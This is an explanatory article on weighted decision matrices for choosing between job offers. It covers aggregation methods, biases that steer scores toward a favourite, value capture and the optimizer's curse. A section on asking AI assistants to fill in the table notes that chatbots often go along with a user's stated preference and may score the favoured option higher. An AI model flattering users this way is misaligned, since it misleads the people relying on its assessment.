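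People can go further and not let strengths offset weaknesses at all. In a lexicographic ordering, the best option on the most important criterion wins, and the other criteria only break ties. If pay matters most, Jobs A and D tie at $90,000, and Job A wins on interest. But if Job D paid one dollar more, it would win despite its unbearable work. Few people would want this, and the manual notes that the method has contributed little to government practice.

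Outranking methods, developed in France, are a compromise. One option outranks another if it does at least as well on criteria that carry enough total weight and isn't much worse on any one criterion. Suppose "enough" means 0.6 and "much worse" means three points or more. Job D matches or beats Job B on pay, colleagues and the commute, which have a total weight of 0.7, but it is three points worse on interest, so it does not outrank Job B. Job B does at least as well as Job D only on interest and colleagues, which have a total weight of 0.5, so it does not outrank Job D either. The person avoids a bad recommendation but still lacks a good one. The manual's main criticism is that the two thresholds are rather arbitrary. If the limit were four points, Job D would outrank Job B.

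### The weighted geometric mean

A softer way to penalise a very low score is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. In a weighted geometric mean, the weights become powers:

total = (score on criterion 1)^(weight of criterion 1) × (score on criterion 2)^(weight of criterion 2) × …

with weights that sum to 1. For Job D this is 5^0.4 × 1^0.3 × 4^0.2 × 5^0.1, or about 2.95. What matters is now the ratio between scores. Falling from 2 to 1 halves a score, while falling from 5 to 4 reduces it by only a fifth, so a very low score does much more damage than it would in a sum. The United Nations multiplies scores in this way in its Human Development Index, which ranks countries.

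The table shows the four jobs with the original weights. The last two columns use the same ratings, relabeled 0 to 4 in one and 11 to 15 in the other.

| | Scores (pay, interest, colleagues, commute) | Weighted sum | Geometric mean, labels 1 to 5 | Geometric mean, labels 0 to 4 | Geometric mean, labels 11 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Job A** | 5, 2, 3, 4 | 3.6 | 3.35 | 2.23 | 13.54 |
| **Job B** | 3, 4, 4, 3 | 3.5 | 3.46 | 2.45 | 13.49 |
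| **Job C** | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3.3 | 3.23 | 2.19 | 13.28 |
| **Job D** | 5, 1, 4, 5 | 3.6 | 2.95 | 0 | 13.48 |

With labels from 1 to 5, Job B wins and Job D comes last. This plausible order depends on where zero lies. If the lowest label is 0, multiplying makes Job D's total zero whatever its pay. If the labels run from 11 to 15, the ratios between them are closer to 1, so Job A wins and Job D is almost level with Job B. A weighted sum would rank the jobs in the same order with any of these labels.

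Tofallis therefore requires a ratio scale, one with a true zero, such as money or length. An advantage is that the choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking, since counting pay in cents instead of dollars multiplies every job's total by the same number. For a quality with no natural unit, he suggests giving the best option 100 and telling people that 50 means half as good and 0 means the quality is absent. But people may not know what half as good a team would be. To rate how interesting the work is, they would have to decide which level is so bad that nothing else about the job could matter, and someone who scores from 1 to 5 only because the worksheet uses that scale has not made that decision.

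A geometric mean also counts a rise from 1 to 2 as much as a rise from 2 to 4. Someone who chose anchors so that each one-point step is equally valuable shouldn't multiply their scores, because on their scale the second rise is worth twice as much.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a geometric mean ranks options exactly as a weighted sum would if the person replaced every score with its logarithm. The logarithm drops without limit as the score approaches zero. Smith and Dyer use logarithms in this way to turn their example, health multiplied by the square root of length of life, into a sum. Choosing between multiplying and adding is therefore mostly a choice about the shape of the value functions.

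To make that choice, Tofallis suggests asking how many units of one criterion you would give up for one more unit of another, and whether that rate would stay the same across the whole range of the options. If it would, you can add the raw figures. If you would instead give up a constant percentage of one criterion for each 1% gain in the other, multiplying them fits better. If neither description fits, neither simple formula is right. On the pay curve built earlier, each extra point is a raise of 28% to 36%, which is close to a constant percentage, so adding those scores treats pay much as multiplying the salaries would.

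The choice between adding and multiplying matters most when an option is very weak on one criterion. Tofallis compared a published ranking of British business schools, which added standardised scores, with his own, which multiplied the raw figures. Across 83 schools, the average difference was less than one place, and 17 of the top 30 had the same rank in both. But the schools near the top were probably decent on all four measures. Among the job offers, the two methods give different results mainly for Job D.

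A geometric mean is also more sensitive than a weighted sum to a mistake in a low score. If Job D's score for work should have been 2, its weighted sum would rise by 0.3, but its geometric mean would rise by 0.68, moving the job from last place to first. So the person should check the lowest scores carefully before multiplying.

### Multiplying real quantities

Some criteria multiply together to give one result, and the natural way to combine them is to estimate that result. Suppose two start-ups offer share options. The first has a 2% chance of success, in which case its options would be worth $400,000. The second has a 30% chance, and its options would be worth $80,000. On average, the first set is worth $8,000 and the second $24,000.

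A matrix with separate columns for size and chance can reverse this. In one such matrix, the size score runs from 1 for nothing to 5 for $400,000, and the chance score runs from 1 for no chance to 5 for a 50% chance. The first start-up scores 5 for size and 1.16 for chance, and the second scores 1.8 and 3.4. With equal weights, the first wins by 3.08 to 2.60, although its options are worth a third as much. A large payout is worth nothing without a chance of getting it, and no choice of weights can make the sum of the two scores reflect that.

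The person can multiply the two factors and enter the result in the matrix as part of pay. Spread over four years, the options add $2,000 a year at the first start-up and $6,000 at the second. Someone choosing between projects can multiply scale by probability of success in the same way. The result is in dollars or people helped, so others can also compare it with what happens.

The drawback of multiplying is that large errors in the factors carry through to the result. If the first company's real chance is 10%, its options are worth $40,000 and the comparison flips. In the matrix, its chance score would have risen only from 1.16 to 1.8. The matrix barely reflects this fivefold increase in true value, but it also limits the damage from a careless guess, which is partly why AIM's writer preferred a matrix when time is short. An average can also overstate what a gamble is worth to someone who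 needs a steady income. And multiplying doesn't work for criteria like colleagues, which have no quantity to multiply.

### Whether different things can be added at all

A more radical objection is that a weighted total is meaningless because it adds things of different kinds. You can add metres to feet after converting one into the other, because both are lengths, but you can't add $90,000 to a 30-minute commute and a pleasant team. Converting everything into points of "goodness" doesn't seem to help. If a pleasant team and a short commute are both worth some number of points, then a pleasant team must be worth some number of minutes, and there's no fact about how many. On this view, people who make up the conversion rates are choosing by intuition and adjusting the numbers to agree with it. The objectors would instead accept any option that is good enough on every criterion.

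Decision analysts reply that a properly built matrix never adds dollars to minutes, because value functions and swing weights first put everything into one unit, which is how much the person values a change. Smith and Dyer show that the unit can be money. They imagine a doctor who would be just as happy earning $100,000 a year in Los Angeles as $120,000 in Ann Arbor at an equally prestigious hospital. Living in Los Angeles is therefore worth $20,000 a year to her. She can price prestige the same way, add the values of each job's location and prestige to its salary, and compare the offers in dollars.

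The person with the job offers has also answered the question about the team. On their swing weights, going from a 3 to a 4 for colleagues is worth 30 points, the same as cutting the commute from 70 minutes to about 43. Unlike the number of feet in a metre, this rate depends on what this person would accept, so if they don't agree with it, they should change the weights.

Setting pass marks doesn't avoid the problem either. Jobs A, B and C could all pass on everything, and the person would still have to choose one. If they raise the marks until only one job passes, they are implicitly deciding how much pay is worth how much interesting work.

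The objection is still right about most worksheets, including the first table of job offers, where the person wrote down scores and weights without asking what a point was worth. The rates also hold only under certain conditions. Smith and Dyer point out that, in the doctor's case, adding a fixed $20,000 assumes that Los Angeles is worth the same to her at every salary, although she might pay more to live there if she earned more. A value function for salary can handle that, but no single rate works when the trade-off depends on a third criterion, as with weekends and friends. The method also can't supply preferences that the person doesn't have.

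Sometimes the person may have no rate at which they would trade one criterion for another. *Multi-criteria analysis* distinguishes between finding two options equally good and finding them hard to compare, and outranking methods allow for both. To tell which it is, the person can imagine that one of two evenly matched jobs pays $500 more. If the jobs were equally good, the extra $500 would settle the choice. If the person is still just as torn, they have not yet worked out how the jobs compare, and a small difference between the totals is not a reason to choose either.

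## Filling in the numbers without steering the result

Having a favourite can make the total misleading even if a person has chosen sensible criteria, built good scales and answered the swing questions carefully. This rarely takes deliberate cheating, because most cells in a decision matrix have a range of reasonable answers. Someone who hopes one job will win can pick the favourable end of each range and still be able to defend every answer.

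Suppose the person with the three job offers got on well with the manager at Job C. On the original scores, Job C comes last at 3.3, against 3.6 for Job A and 3.5 for Job B, and changing the weights can at most bring it level. The scores are easier to change. The person remembers the manager mentioning a new project and raises interest from 3 to 4, then realises they could read on the train and raises the commute from 2 to 3. Job C now totals 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 3.7 and wins.

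Job B trails by only 0.1, so a much smaller bias would put it ahead. Scoring it just over 0.1 points too high on every criterion would be enough, and people are unlikely to notice an error that small in their own opinion of a team.

### How weights drift towards a favourite

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, measured this drift with job offers. They asked 80 students to imagine they were about to graduate, to rate various features of a job, and to say how much weight salary, vacation, commute and office should have. After an unrelated task, the students saw two offers. One paid $800 more than the industry average of $40,000 and had generous vacation, but came with a cubicle and a 40-minute commute. The other paid $600 less than the average and had little vacation, but offered a private office and an 18-minute commute. For half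 of the students, the first job was in a fun part of town and the second in a dull industrial area. For the other half, the locations were swapped.

The location settled most of the choices. When the job with the private office was in the fun area, 92% of students took it, and when it was in the dull area, 72% took the other job. When the students rated everything again, their weights on the office, the commute and vacation had shifted in favour of the job they had chosen, and only the weight on salary had not. Good restaurants nearby don't make a private office more important, so the location gave no reason for that shift. Ratings that were unrelated at the start were now also correlated, and students who had come to like the private office more tended to care less about the extra vacation.

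A second experiment, with another 80 students, tested whether the drift starts before people commit to a choice. Location played no part this time. The students heard that a takeover might eliminate one of the jobs, so they should wait before deciding, and they gave their ratings while they waited. Among those who went on to choose the better-paid job, an index of how far the ratings favoured the other job fell from −0.11 to −0.23 during the wait and to −0.27 after the decision. About three quarters of the shift came before the decision. Students who chose the private office shifted much less, and only the weight on the commute diverged clearly between the two groups. The drift seems to be weaker when nothing in particular pushes a person towards one option.

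The students' preferences probably didn't shift because they were learning what they wanted. In *The Elasticity of Preferences*, participants repeated the same choice six to eight weeks later. Their preferences had gone back to nearly where they started, and then shifted again to support the second choice, whichever option that was. Lee and Holyoak (2024) discuss a model in which thinking hard about similar options makes people's estimates of their value more accurate, but they point out that it assumes the changes last.

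People who consider themselves objective can still fit their criteria to a candidate. Experiments from 2005 and 2007 found that evaluators hiring a police chief adjusted the qualifications they thought mattered to favour a male applicant, and that those who did so thought themselves more objective. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Creative destruction in science*, repeated the work with a larger sample and got nearly the opposite result. Men now favoured the female applicant, and people who saw themselves as highly objective tended to choose criteria that helped her. The original finding about discrimination did not hold up, but in both versions some people chose criteria that suited a particular candidate.

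### Why a finished table is hard to reopen

In a 2017 post on his blog, Putanumonit, Jacob Falkovich advises readers to skip the spreadsheet if their gut has already decided. He argues that the numbers will favour that decision, and that a "pretty spreadsheet" will make it easier to rationalise and harder to revisit.

This happens partly because the table shows the current scores but not how they changed. Job C's 4 for interest looks like any other 4, even though it used to be a 3. The person's liking for one manager has raised the scores on two criteria that seem unrelated. To reopen the choice, they would have to question each of those scores separately, and each has a plausible reason behind it.

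Someone who adjusts their weights may later sincerely believe they held them all along. *Positive Illusions* (2005) followed graduating students through their job searches in two year-long studies and found that they believed their preferences had been more consistent than they were. The students with this illusion also felt better during the search, were happier with the outcome and received more offers, so it may have some benefits. But a person who wants to know whether they chose well should keep a dated copy of their first weights and scores, with a few words of explanation for each.

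### Choosing between two partners by spreadsheet

Falkovich had tried the method himself. In April 2015 he began seeing two women, and by May he had to choose between them. He reviewed his earlier long-term relationships to work out what he wanted and listed fifteen characteristics in five categories: ordinary days together, attraction and sex, social life, building a future, and reciprocity (whether the admiration was mutual). To set the scales, he rated former girlfriends and female friends. The women with whom he had had the best relationships scored higher than the short-lived flings, which made him more confident in the exercise.

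He then split 100 points of weight among the categories, giving 27 each to reciprocity and ordinary days, 8 to social life, and 38 in total to the other two. He thought reciprocity should have had 50, since it is half of a relationship, but he knew much less about what the women thought of him than about what he thought of them.

Cutting a weight because the scores are guesses is a reasonable shortcut. If the other categories keep their proportions, cutting reciprocity from 50 points to 27 means it no longer weighs as much as everything else combined, but only 27/73, or 0.37, as much. This has the same effect on the ranking as leaving the weight at 50 and shrinking the gap between the two women's reciprocity scores to 37% of his guess. Shrinking the gap is cleaner because the weight still reflects how much he cares about reciprocity, and he can widen the gap again as he learns more. With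 either method, the size of the cut is also a guess, and it gives anyone with a favourite an excuse to discount whichever criterion counts against that favourite.

Falkovich expected one woman to score slightly higher, but the other scored far higher. The biggest differences were in ordinary days and building a future. He based those scores on thin evidence, such as a single conversation, that he says he would not have thought of if he hadn't made himself consider one attribute at a time. Two days later he broke up with the woman he had expected to score higher. By the time he wrote the post, he had proposed to the other, and she had accepted.

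The case shows that a table can surprise the person who made it, so it doesn't always just repeat a conscious preference. But it is weak evidence that the table helped Falkovich choose better. He never found out how the other relationship would have gone, and people whose spreadsheets led them into unhappy marriages have less reason to publish the story. Falkovich says it is hard to tell whether the matrix changed his decision or only cleared his mind. One commenter thought his descriptions of the two women made the winner obvious. He may already have been leaning that way, or two happy years may have influenced how he described them.

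### What to settle before scoring

The first safeguard is to decide how the totals will be used before calculating them. Falkovich suggests three rules: take the option with the highest total, take it only if the lead is large enough, or use the totals only to cut a long list to two or three. He admits he skipped this step with the two women. Without a rule, a person can treat a lead of 0.1 as decisive when their favourite has it and as noise when another job does. It also helps to write down the current favourite. If no result would change the person's mind, they can skip the table.

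Next, they should fix the weights before scoring anything, so that they can't choose weights to suit a result. Tierney and colleagues describe a test of this idea on a different kind of judgement. Participants assessed studies comparing home care with day care for children, which used two different research methods. People who hadn't committed to a standard rejected the method of a study whose findings contradicted their beliefs. Those who had to say beforehand which method they considered more valid showed no such bias. Contrary to an earlier study, this experiment found that people were swayed by their beliefs rather than their hopes. Someone may therefore steer a matrix towards Job C merely because they expect it to be the best, even if they are trying to be fair.

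Swing weighting requires knowing the worst and best levels on offer, but a person can still fix the weights first by listing those levels without the jobs. They can then compare a raise from $60,000 to $90,000 with a commute cut from 70 minutes to 30 without seeing which job offers what. Simon and colleagues did much the same in their first questionnaire, where students weighted each feature with its high and low values in view but had not yet seen the offers. Someone who already knows the offers by heart can ask the swing questions about the fixed ends of a global scale instead. Anyone who later learns something that changes a weight should make the change before looking at the totals and note the reason.

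The third safeguard is to anchor the scales on options that are not under consideration. If the person uses Job C's team to define a 5 for colleagues, Job C gets a 5 whatever its team is like. Falkovich illustrates the alternative with a scale for how cuddly a pet is, on which a snail gets 1, a short-haired dog 3 and the fluffiest rabbit 5. A hedgehog falls between the snail and the dog, so it gets a 2, with little room for argument. Someone choosing a job can anchor the scales on their past jobs and those of close friends. They can then check, as Falkovich did with his former girlfriends, whether the jobs they were happiest in score highest. If not, the criteria or weights probably need revising.

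### Scoring one criterion at a time

The last safeguard is to score every job on one criterion before moving on to the next. This helps prevent the halo effect, the tendency for an overall impression of something to colour judgements of its separate qualities. If Job A's salary impresses the person so much that they add half a point to its scores for interest, colleagues and commute, its total rises by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, as much as another three quarters of a point on pay would add. The table then counts the salary twice, once under pay and again in the other three scores.

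In *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) found in all three experiments that an early opinion affected later ratings when people looked at only one option. In two of the experiments the researchers created the early opinion, so the pattern can't have arisen only because good options tend to have good features.

Scoring every job on one criterion before moving to the next changes the question from "How good is Job C's team?" to "Is Job C's team better than Job B's?", which is harder to answer with a general feeling about Job C. Comparison also makes some features easier to judge. *Ameliorating Mental Mistakes in Tradeoff Studies* (Smith, Son and colleagues, 2007) cites an experiment with two music dictionaries. People who saw only one judged it mostly by its condition, and were generally willing to pay more for the one in better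 shape. People who saw both could tell that the other had many more entries, and most would pay more for it.

Even with this order of work, a favourite can still emerge partway through. *Biased Predecisional Processing of Leading and Nonleading Alternatives* notes that people who learn about options one attribute at a time quickly pick out a leader and then distort what they learn next. *Predecisional distortion of product information* found this in two experiments with made-up brands, so nobody had a preference beforehand. The distortion occurred even when people did not have to choose, and it was about twice as large as the better-known distortion that follows a decision.

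The person can reduce this by scoring interest and colleagues first and pay and the commute last. Pay and commute scores come from figures, so a preference for one team can't change them much, and scoring them late keeps the salary from influencing the other scores. It also helps to hide the finished columns, switch off any running total, and leave a day between criteria. A friend who doesn't know which team the person favours could score the teams from the person's notes.

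Selective rechecking can undo all of this. Smith and colleagues describe patients and doctors who repeat a test when the result is unwelcome and then record only the second reading. They recommend averaging the two unless there is evidence that the first was wrong. Someone who asks again about Job C's dull work, but not about Job A's, does the same thing. If one job is rechecked on a criterion, the others should be too.

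Smith and colleagues reviewed about 200 trade-off studies, mostly by engineering students, and warned that an analyst can use a whole study to try to prove that a favourite option is best. They did not measure how often that happens, and nobody in the experiments above filled in a complete matrix. The case for the safeguards therefore rests on evidence about each step and on how little effort the safeguards take.

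### Asking an AI assistant to fill in the table

Letting a chatbot do the scoring may seem like an easy way to avoid bias, since it has no personal stake in the choice. Researchers have recently tested how well language models draft the parts of a matrix. Most of these tests use the analytic hierarchy process, with the model comparing criteria in pairs to get their weights.

In *CritLens*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 proposes criteria and weights for products with many online reviews, and people correct them. When a procurement manager used it to choose printers, the first set of criteria matched only 59% of the review passages. It omitted clogged printheads, which many buyers complained about, and adding that criterion moved the second-placed printer into first. For a choice of Paris hotels, the model instead included four criteria, such as meeting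 facilities, that no review mentioned.

The pairwise weights were often inconsistent with one another. If pay is twice as important as interest, and interest three times as important as the commute, then pay should be six times as important as the commute. A consistency ratio measures how far a set of comparisons departs from this pattern. It is 0 when the comparisons are fully consistent and about 1 when they are no more consistent than random answers, and the conventional limit is 0.1. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 twenty decisions, from travel to health, and only 67 of its 117 tables of comparisons (57.3%) were within the limit. An automatic repair step brought all of them within the limit.

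In *Doc2AHP* (2026), the same researchers had tested three models on choosing a family hotel with the help of expert documents. On their own, GPT-5.2 passed the consistency check about 89% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 87% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 71%. Adding a correction step made every table pass but hardly improved the final ranking. On a measure where 1 means a perfect top five, the full system scored 0.993 and a version without the correction scored 0.977.

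Consistent weights may still not reflect your priorities. The repair keeps the weights close to the model's original answers, so if those answers describe an average hotel guest, the repaired weights will too. People are not very consistent either. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) reports that small groups of law students produced 20 sets of criteria and comparisons, and the researchers discarded 12 as invalid or inconsistent.

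Han and colleagues then tested whether working through criteria and weights helps a model reach the right answer to 60 legal questions.

| Model | Correct without weighting steps | Correct with weighting steps |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 71.7% | 63.3% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 68.3% | 53.3% |

Only GPT-4o-mini improved, by the equivalent of three questions. A version in which the software created its own team of specialised agents raised its score to 81.7%. All four models are small and older, so their failures are weak evidence about current assistants. But the table shows that asking for a weighted analysis can make a model's answers worse while making them look more careful.

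In these tests, the models got a goal, and sometimes documents, but nobody told them which option the user hoped would win. In ordinary conversation, users often reveal their preference, for example by saying "I'm leaning towards Job C, but I want to be sure." Chatbots often go along with opinions that their users express, so they may well score the preferred option higher. Adding just half a point to each of Job C's scores would raise its total from 3.3 to 3.8 and make it the winner.

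A user can check this by opening two new chats, saying in one that they prefer Job A and in the other that they prefer Job C, and comparing the scores. If the scores differ, the assistant is reflecting the user's opinion. To get a more independent view, they can describe the jobs without naming a favourite and ask about one criterion at a time. They should still set the weights themselves, because the model has no information about their priorities unless someone supplies it. The procurement manager who worked on CritLens pointed out that a design team cares about a printer's colour accuracy, while a finance department cares about how fast it prints on both sides.

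### When the score changes what someone wants

Scoring can also change what a person cares about. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. He describes people with rich and subtle values who enter a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of those values, then let it take over their reasoning. For example, someone takes up walking for their health and ends up pacing the kitchen at midnight to reach a step count.

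Value capture differs from Goodhart's law. Under Goodhart's law, the total stops tracking what the person wants, and they may notice that the winning job feels wrong. With value capture, what they want moves towards the total, so the winning job feels right and the usual advice to check whether it does won't reveal the problem.

Suppose the person measures how interesting a job is by how many days a week they spend on work they would choose, and keeps using that measure after they take a job. A few years later, they turn down a tedious assignment with a colleague they would have learned a lot from, because it would lower their count. They chose the measure because it was easy to check, and it has become their goal.

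Using a matrix once to choose among three offers probably carries little of this risk. Nguyen worries mostly about ready-made measures that institutions give to large numbers of people, and a person who works out their own criteria stays closer to their own values. The risk is greater for someone who fills in a standard worksheet, accepts a chatbot's criteria unchanged, or uses the same matrix every year to review their career.

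Putting values into numbers can also improve the values. Falkovich says he was glad that the spreadsheet helped him understand what he admired in the woman he chose. To tell this apart from value capture, the person can ask why a criterion now matters more to them. A good answer describes something they learned, such as "I found out how much the people I work with affect my evenings", rather than "it has a weight of 0.3".

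Studies disagree on how long such changes last. In *The Elasticity of Preferences* they had mostly faded within two months, but *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites reports of some changes disappearing within minutes and others lasting for years. These studies examined particular choices and did not follow people who consult the same table every year. Anyone who does that can write beside each criterion what it stands for, such as "commute: evenings with friends", and set the weights again each time without looking at the old ones.

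## Why the winning score is usually too high

Even someone who has no favourite and scores every job as honestly as they can should expect the winning job's total to be a little too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and argued that decision analysts did not understand it well.

### From honest scores to an inflated winner

For each job,

total = true value + error.

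Suppose two jobs are both worth exactly 3.5, and each total is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, so each job's error is zero on average. In three of the four equally likely cases, at least one total is too high, and the winner scores 3.7. In the fourth, both totals are too low, and the winner scores 3.3. The average winning total is 3.6, although neither job is worth more than 3.5. With a third such job, the average rises to 3.65.

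The jobs don't need to be equally good. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) has a short proof that covers any list of jobs. Here, the winner is the job with the highest total, and the best job is the one with the highest true value. These may be different jobs.

1. The winner's total is at least as high as the best job's total, or it would not have won.
2. The winner's true value is no higher than the best job's true value.
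3. So the winner's total overstates its true value by at least as much as the best job's total overstates its own.
4. The overstatement for the best job is just that job's error, which averages zero.

On average, then, the winner's total is too high, and the person should expect some disappointment, unless the best job is certain to win. In that case, the total is right on average.

### How large the disappointment is

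In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the option with that estimate falls short of it by 0.85 on average.

The effect is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one is then more likely to win on merit. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. An error in the simulation made the figures in the original paper too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*. The table gives gaps and disappointment in standard deviations of the error.

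| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Printed in 2006 | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

When the gap is 1, the person picks the best option about three times in four but is still disappointed by more than half a standard deviation on average.

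For the job offers, errors of about 0.7 of a point in judging interest and colleagues give each total an error of about 0.25. If the jobs' true values were 0.1 apart, or 0.4 standard deviations of that error, the winning total would be about 0.2 too high on average, which is twice Job A's lead over Job B. The best job would win only half the time.

A longer list of options inflates the winning score more. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes an AI textbook's estimate that the best-looking of 30 equally good options will be overrated by about 2 standard deviations of the scoring error. If that standard deviation is 0.25 points, the top job on a list of 30 equal ones would be overrated by about half a point.

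Choosing the highest total can still be the right decision. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is "not that the optimizer is making bad decisions" but that a naive estimate of the result is too optimistic. If someone takes Job A and finds it slightly worse than expected, that doesn't show that Job B would have been better.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes between the loss from choosing the wrong option and the error in predicting the chosen option's value. Suppose Job A is really worth 3.3 and Job B 3.5, but their totals are 3.6 and 3.5. The winning total is 0.3 above Job A's true value and 0.1 above Job B's. The difference, 0.2, is the loss from choosing Job A, which the paper calls regret. In the paper's simulations of experiments that compare treatments, choosing the treatment with the highest estimate did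 best at keeping regret low. Corrected estimates were better at predicting how the winner would perform, except when the treatments differed a lot.

The forecast matters when the person has to compare the winner with something outside the list, such as staying in their present job.

### Pulling each total toward the average

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each total with a prior, which is what the person would have expected of such a job before scoring it. They call this "disciplined skepticism". If both true values and errors follow bell curves, the calculation is

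adjusted total = prior mean + share kept × (total − prior mean),

share kept = spread² ÷ (spread² + noise²).

The prior mean is the average true value of jobs like these. The spread is the standard deviation of their true values, and the noise is the standard deviation of the error in the total. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage.

The formula works because totals vary with both the real differences between jobs and the errors in scoring them. When the two are independent, their squared standard deviations add up, so the share kept is the fraction of the variation that comes from real differences. If that share is half, a job that scores one point above average is, on average, half a point better than average.

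Suppose the prior mean is 3.467, the average of the three original totals, the spread is 0.3, and the noise is 0.25 for every job. The share kept is then 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.0625), or 0.59.

| | Total | Adjusted total |
|---|---|---|
| **Job A** | 3.6 | 3.55 |
| **Job B** | 3.5 | 3.49 |
| **Job C** | 3.3 | 3.37 |

The order hasn't changed, and it can't when the noise is equal, because the formula moves every total the same proportion of the way toward the same point. But if the person scores their present job at 3.57 and knows it well enough that the score needs no adjustment, Job A's adjusted total is now just below it.

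If all the scores are equally noisy, correcting for the noise is guaranteed to leave the options in the same order only when the errors roughly follow a bell curve. Demski and Garrabrant describe a measurement that is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, for a quantity that is rarely more than 2 away from zero. A reading of 10.2 almost certainly means 0.2 and a reading of −8.5 almost certainly means 1.5, so the option with the much lower reading is almost certainly better.

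### When the adjustment changes the winner

Some totals are often noisier than others, because people know some options better. Suppose the $90,000 for Job A turns out to include commission, and the person has had only one phone call with the firm. Job A's scores could easily be off by two points on pay and one point each on interest and colleagues, which gives its total a noise of about 0.9. The person has spent a trial week at Job B, so the noise in its total is only 0.15.

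| | Total | Noise | Share kept | Adjusted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Job A** | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 3.48 |
| **Job B** | 3.5 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 3.49 |

Job A keeps only a tenth of its distance above the average and Job B keeps four fifths, so Job B moves ahead. Job C stays below the average however noisy its total is.

The adjustment puts Job B ahead by only 0.01, which is little reason to choose it. On these assumptions, there is still a 48% chance that Job A is the better job. Job A's true value could easily be 0.3 above or below its adjusted total, against 0.13 for Job B, so a second conversation with Job A's firm is more useful than another day at Job B.

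The reversal can be much larger when there are many poorly known options. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post imagined ten boxes of gold coins labeled with estimates. The first box had a very reliable estimate of 50. The other nine had randomly generated estimates that could be off by up to 19 coins: 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Five of these looked better than the reliable box, but each of the nine held 45 coins.

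### Where the prior comes from

To make the adjustment, the person needs the prior mean, the spread and the noise. An organisation that runs many similar tests can estimate all three from its own results. *SAGE* (2026) does this for changes to a language model's instructions. The noise was larger than the spread of the real gains, so the adjustment removed most of each apparent gain above the average.

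Three job offers are too few to estimate the prior mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation of their totals is about 0.15, less than the 0.25 that noise alone would tend to produce. Taken literally, that means the jobs don't differ at all and the person should score each of them 3.467. The person can get better estimates by scoring their earlier jobs, and those of close friends, with the same criteria and weights, then taking the average and standard deviation of the results. They can estimate the noise by asking how far off they were about each job before they started it. If the prior is uncertain, Smith and Winkler suggest pulling totals toward a point between the prior mean and the average of the current list.

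Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, objects that people rarely have enough information to form a sound prior. A "wrong-way reduction" is a solution that replaces a hard problem with a harder one, in this case by requiring data that nobody has. Assuming all possibilities are equally likely doesn't help, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". The former analyst prefers to evaluate an option with several different models and trust it more if it does well in all of them.

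The numbers above partly support this objection. If the prior mean were 3.5 instead of 3.467, Job A would lead again, by 3.51 to 3.50. If the person's earlier jobs averaged 3.0, Job B would win by 3.40 to 3.06. Nobody can know their prior mean to within 0.03, so the choice of prior can decide the winner.

But leaving the totals alone also assumes that the spread of true values is infinite. True values between 1 and 5 can't have a standard deviation above 2, and even at that extreme, a total with a noise of 0.9 should keep only 83% of its distance from the average. Some adjustment is therefore always right, although the person may not know how much. A rough prior is enough to make them suspicious of a front-runner they barely know, but it can't settle a difference of a few hundredths.

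In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski withdrew his earlier claim that this kind of Bayesian estimate fully solves the problem, because it removes predictable disappointment only if the prior is correct. He thinks calibration works better, which means checking past estimates against what happened and correcting any consistent error. Someone can do this by writing down the winning total each time they use a matrix and scoring the choice again a year later. If winners have turned out 0.3 lower on average, they should expect the next winner to drop by about as much. Few people choose jobs often enough to learn much this way, but they may also have past choices of flats, courses or holidays to check.

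### Adjusting single scores and looking again

It can be easier to adjust the scores than the total. Adam Salisbury, a researcher at GiveWell, says it mostly guards against the curse by discounting doubtful inputs to its estimates. A study found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their incomes as adults, but nobody had replicated the result and it seemed implausibly large, so GiveWell multiplies the effect by 0.13. It takes trial results for a seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value. Salisbury argues that people can judge whether an effect on income is plausible more easily than whether a cost-effectiveness figure is. He acknowledges that GiveWell can't check whether its discounts make its estimates more accurate, because it doesn't observe the true effects.

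With this method, a person scoring the job offers can treat a salary in a contract differently from an impression of a team. Suppose Job A's $90,000 is fixed salary after all. The person leaves the scores for pay and the commute unchanged and adjusts those for interest and colleagues, using a prior mean of 3, a spread of 1 and a noise of 0.7. This moves each adjusted score about a third of the way toward 3. Job B's two 4s become 3.67, and Job A's 2 for interest becomes 2.33. The totals are then 3.70 for Job A and 3.34 for Job B, so Job A's lead grows from 0.1 to 0.36.

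Job A's total has gone up, even though it was the winner. The winner's curse holds on average, but a particular winner can be underrated if its doubtful scores are low. Adjusting the total as a whole missed this because it treated the salary as uncertain too. The result assumes that 3 is a fair expectation for interest at both jobs. If well-paid jobs in this field are usually dull, the person should pull Job A's interest score toward a lower number.

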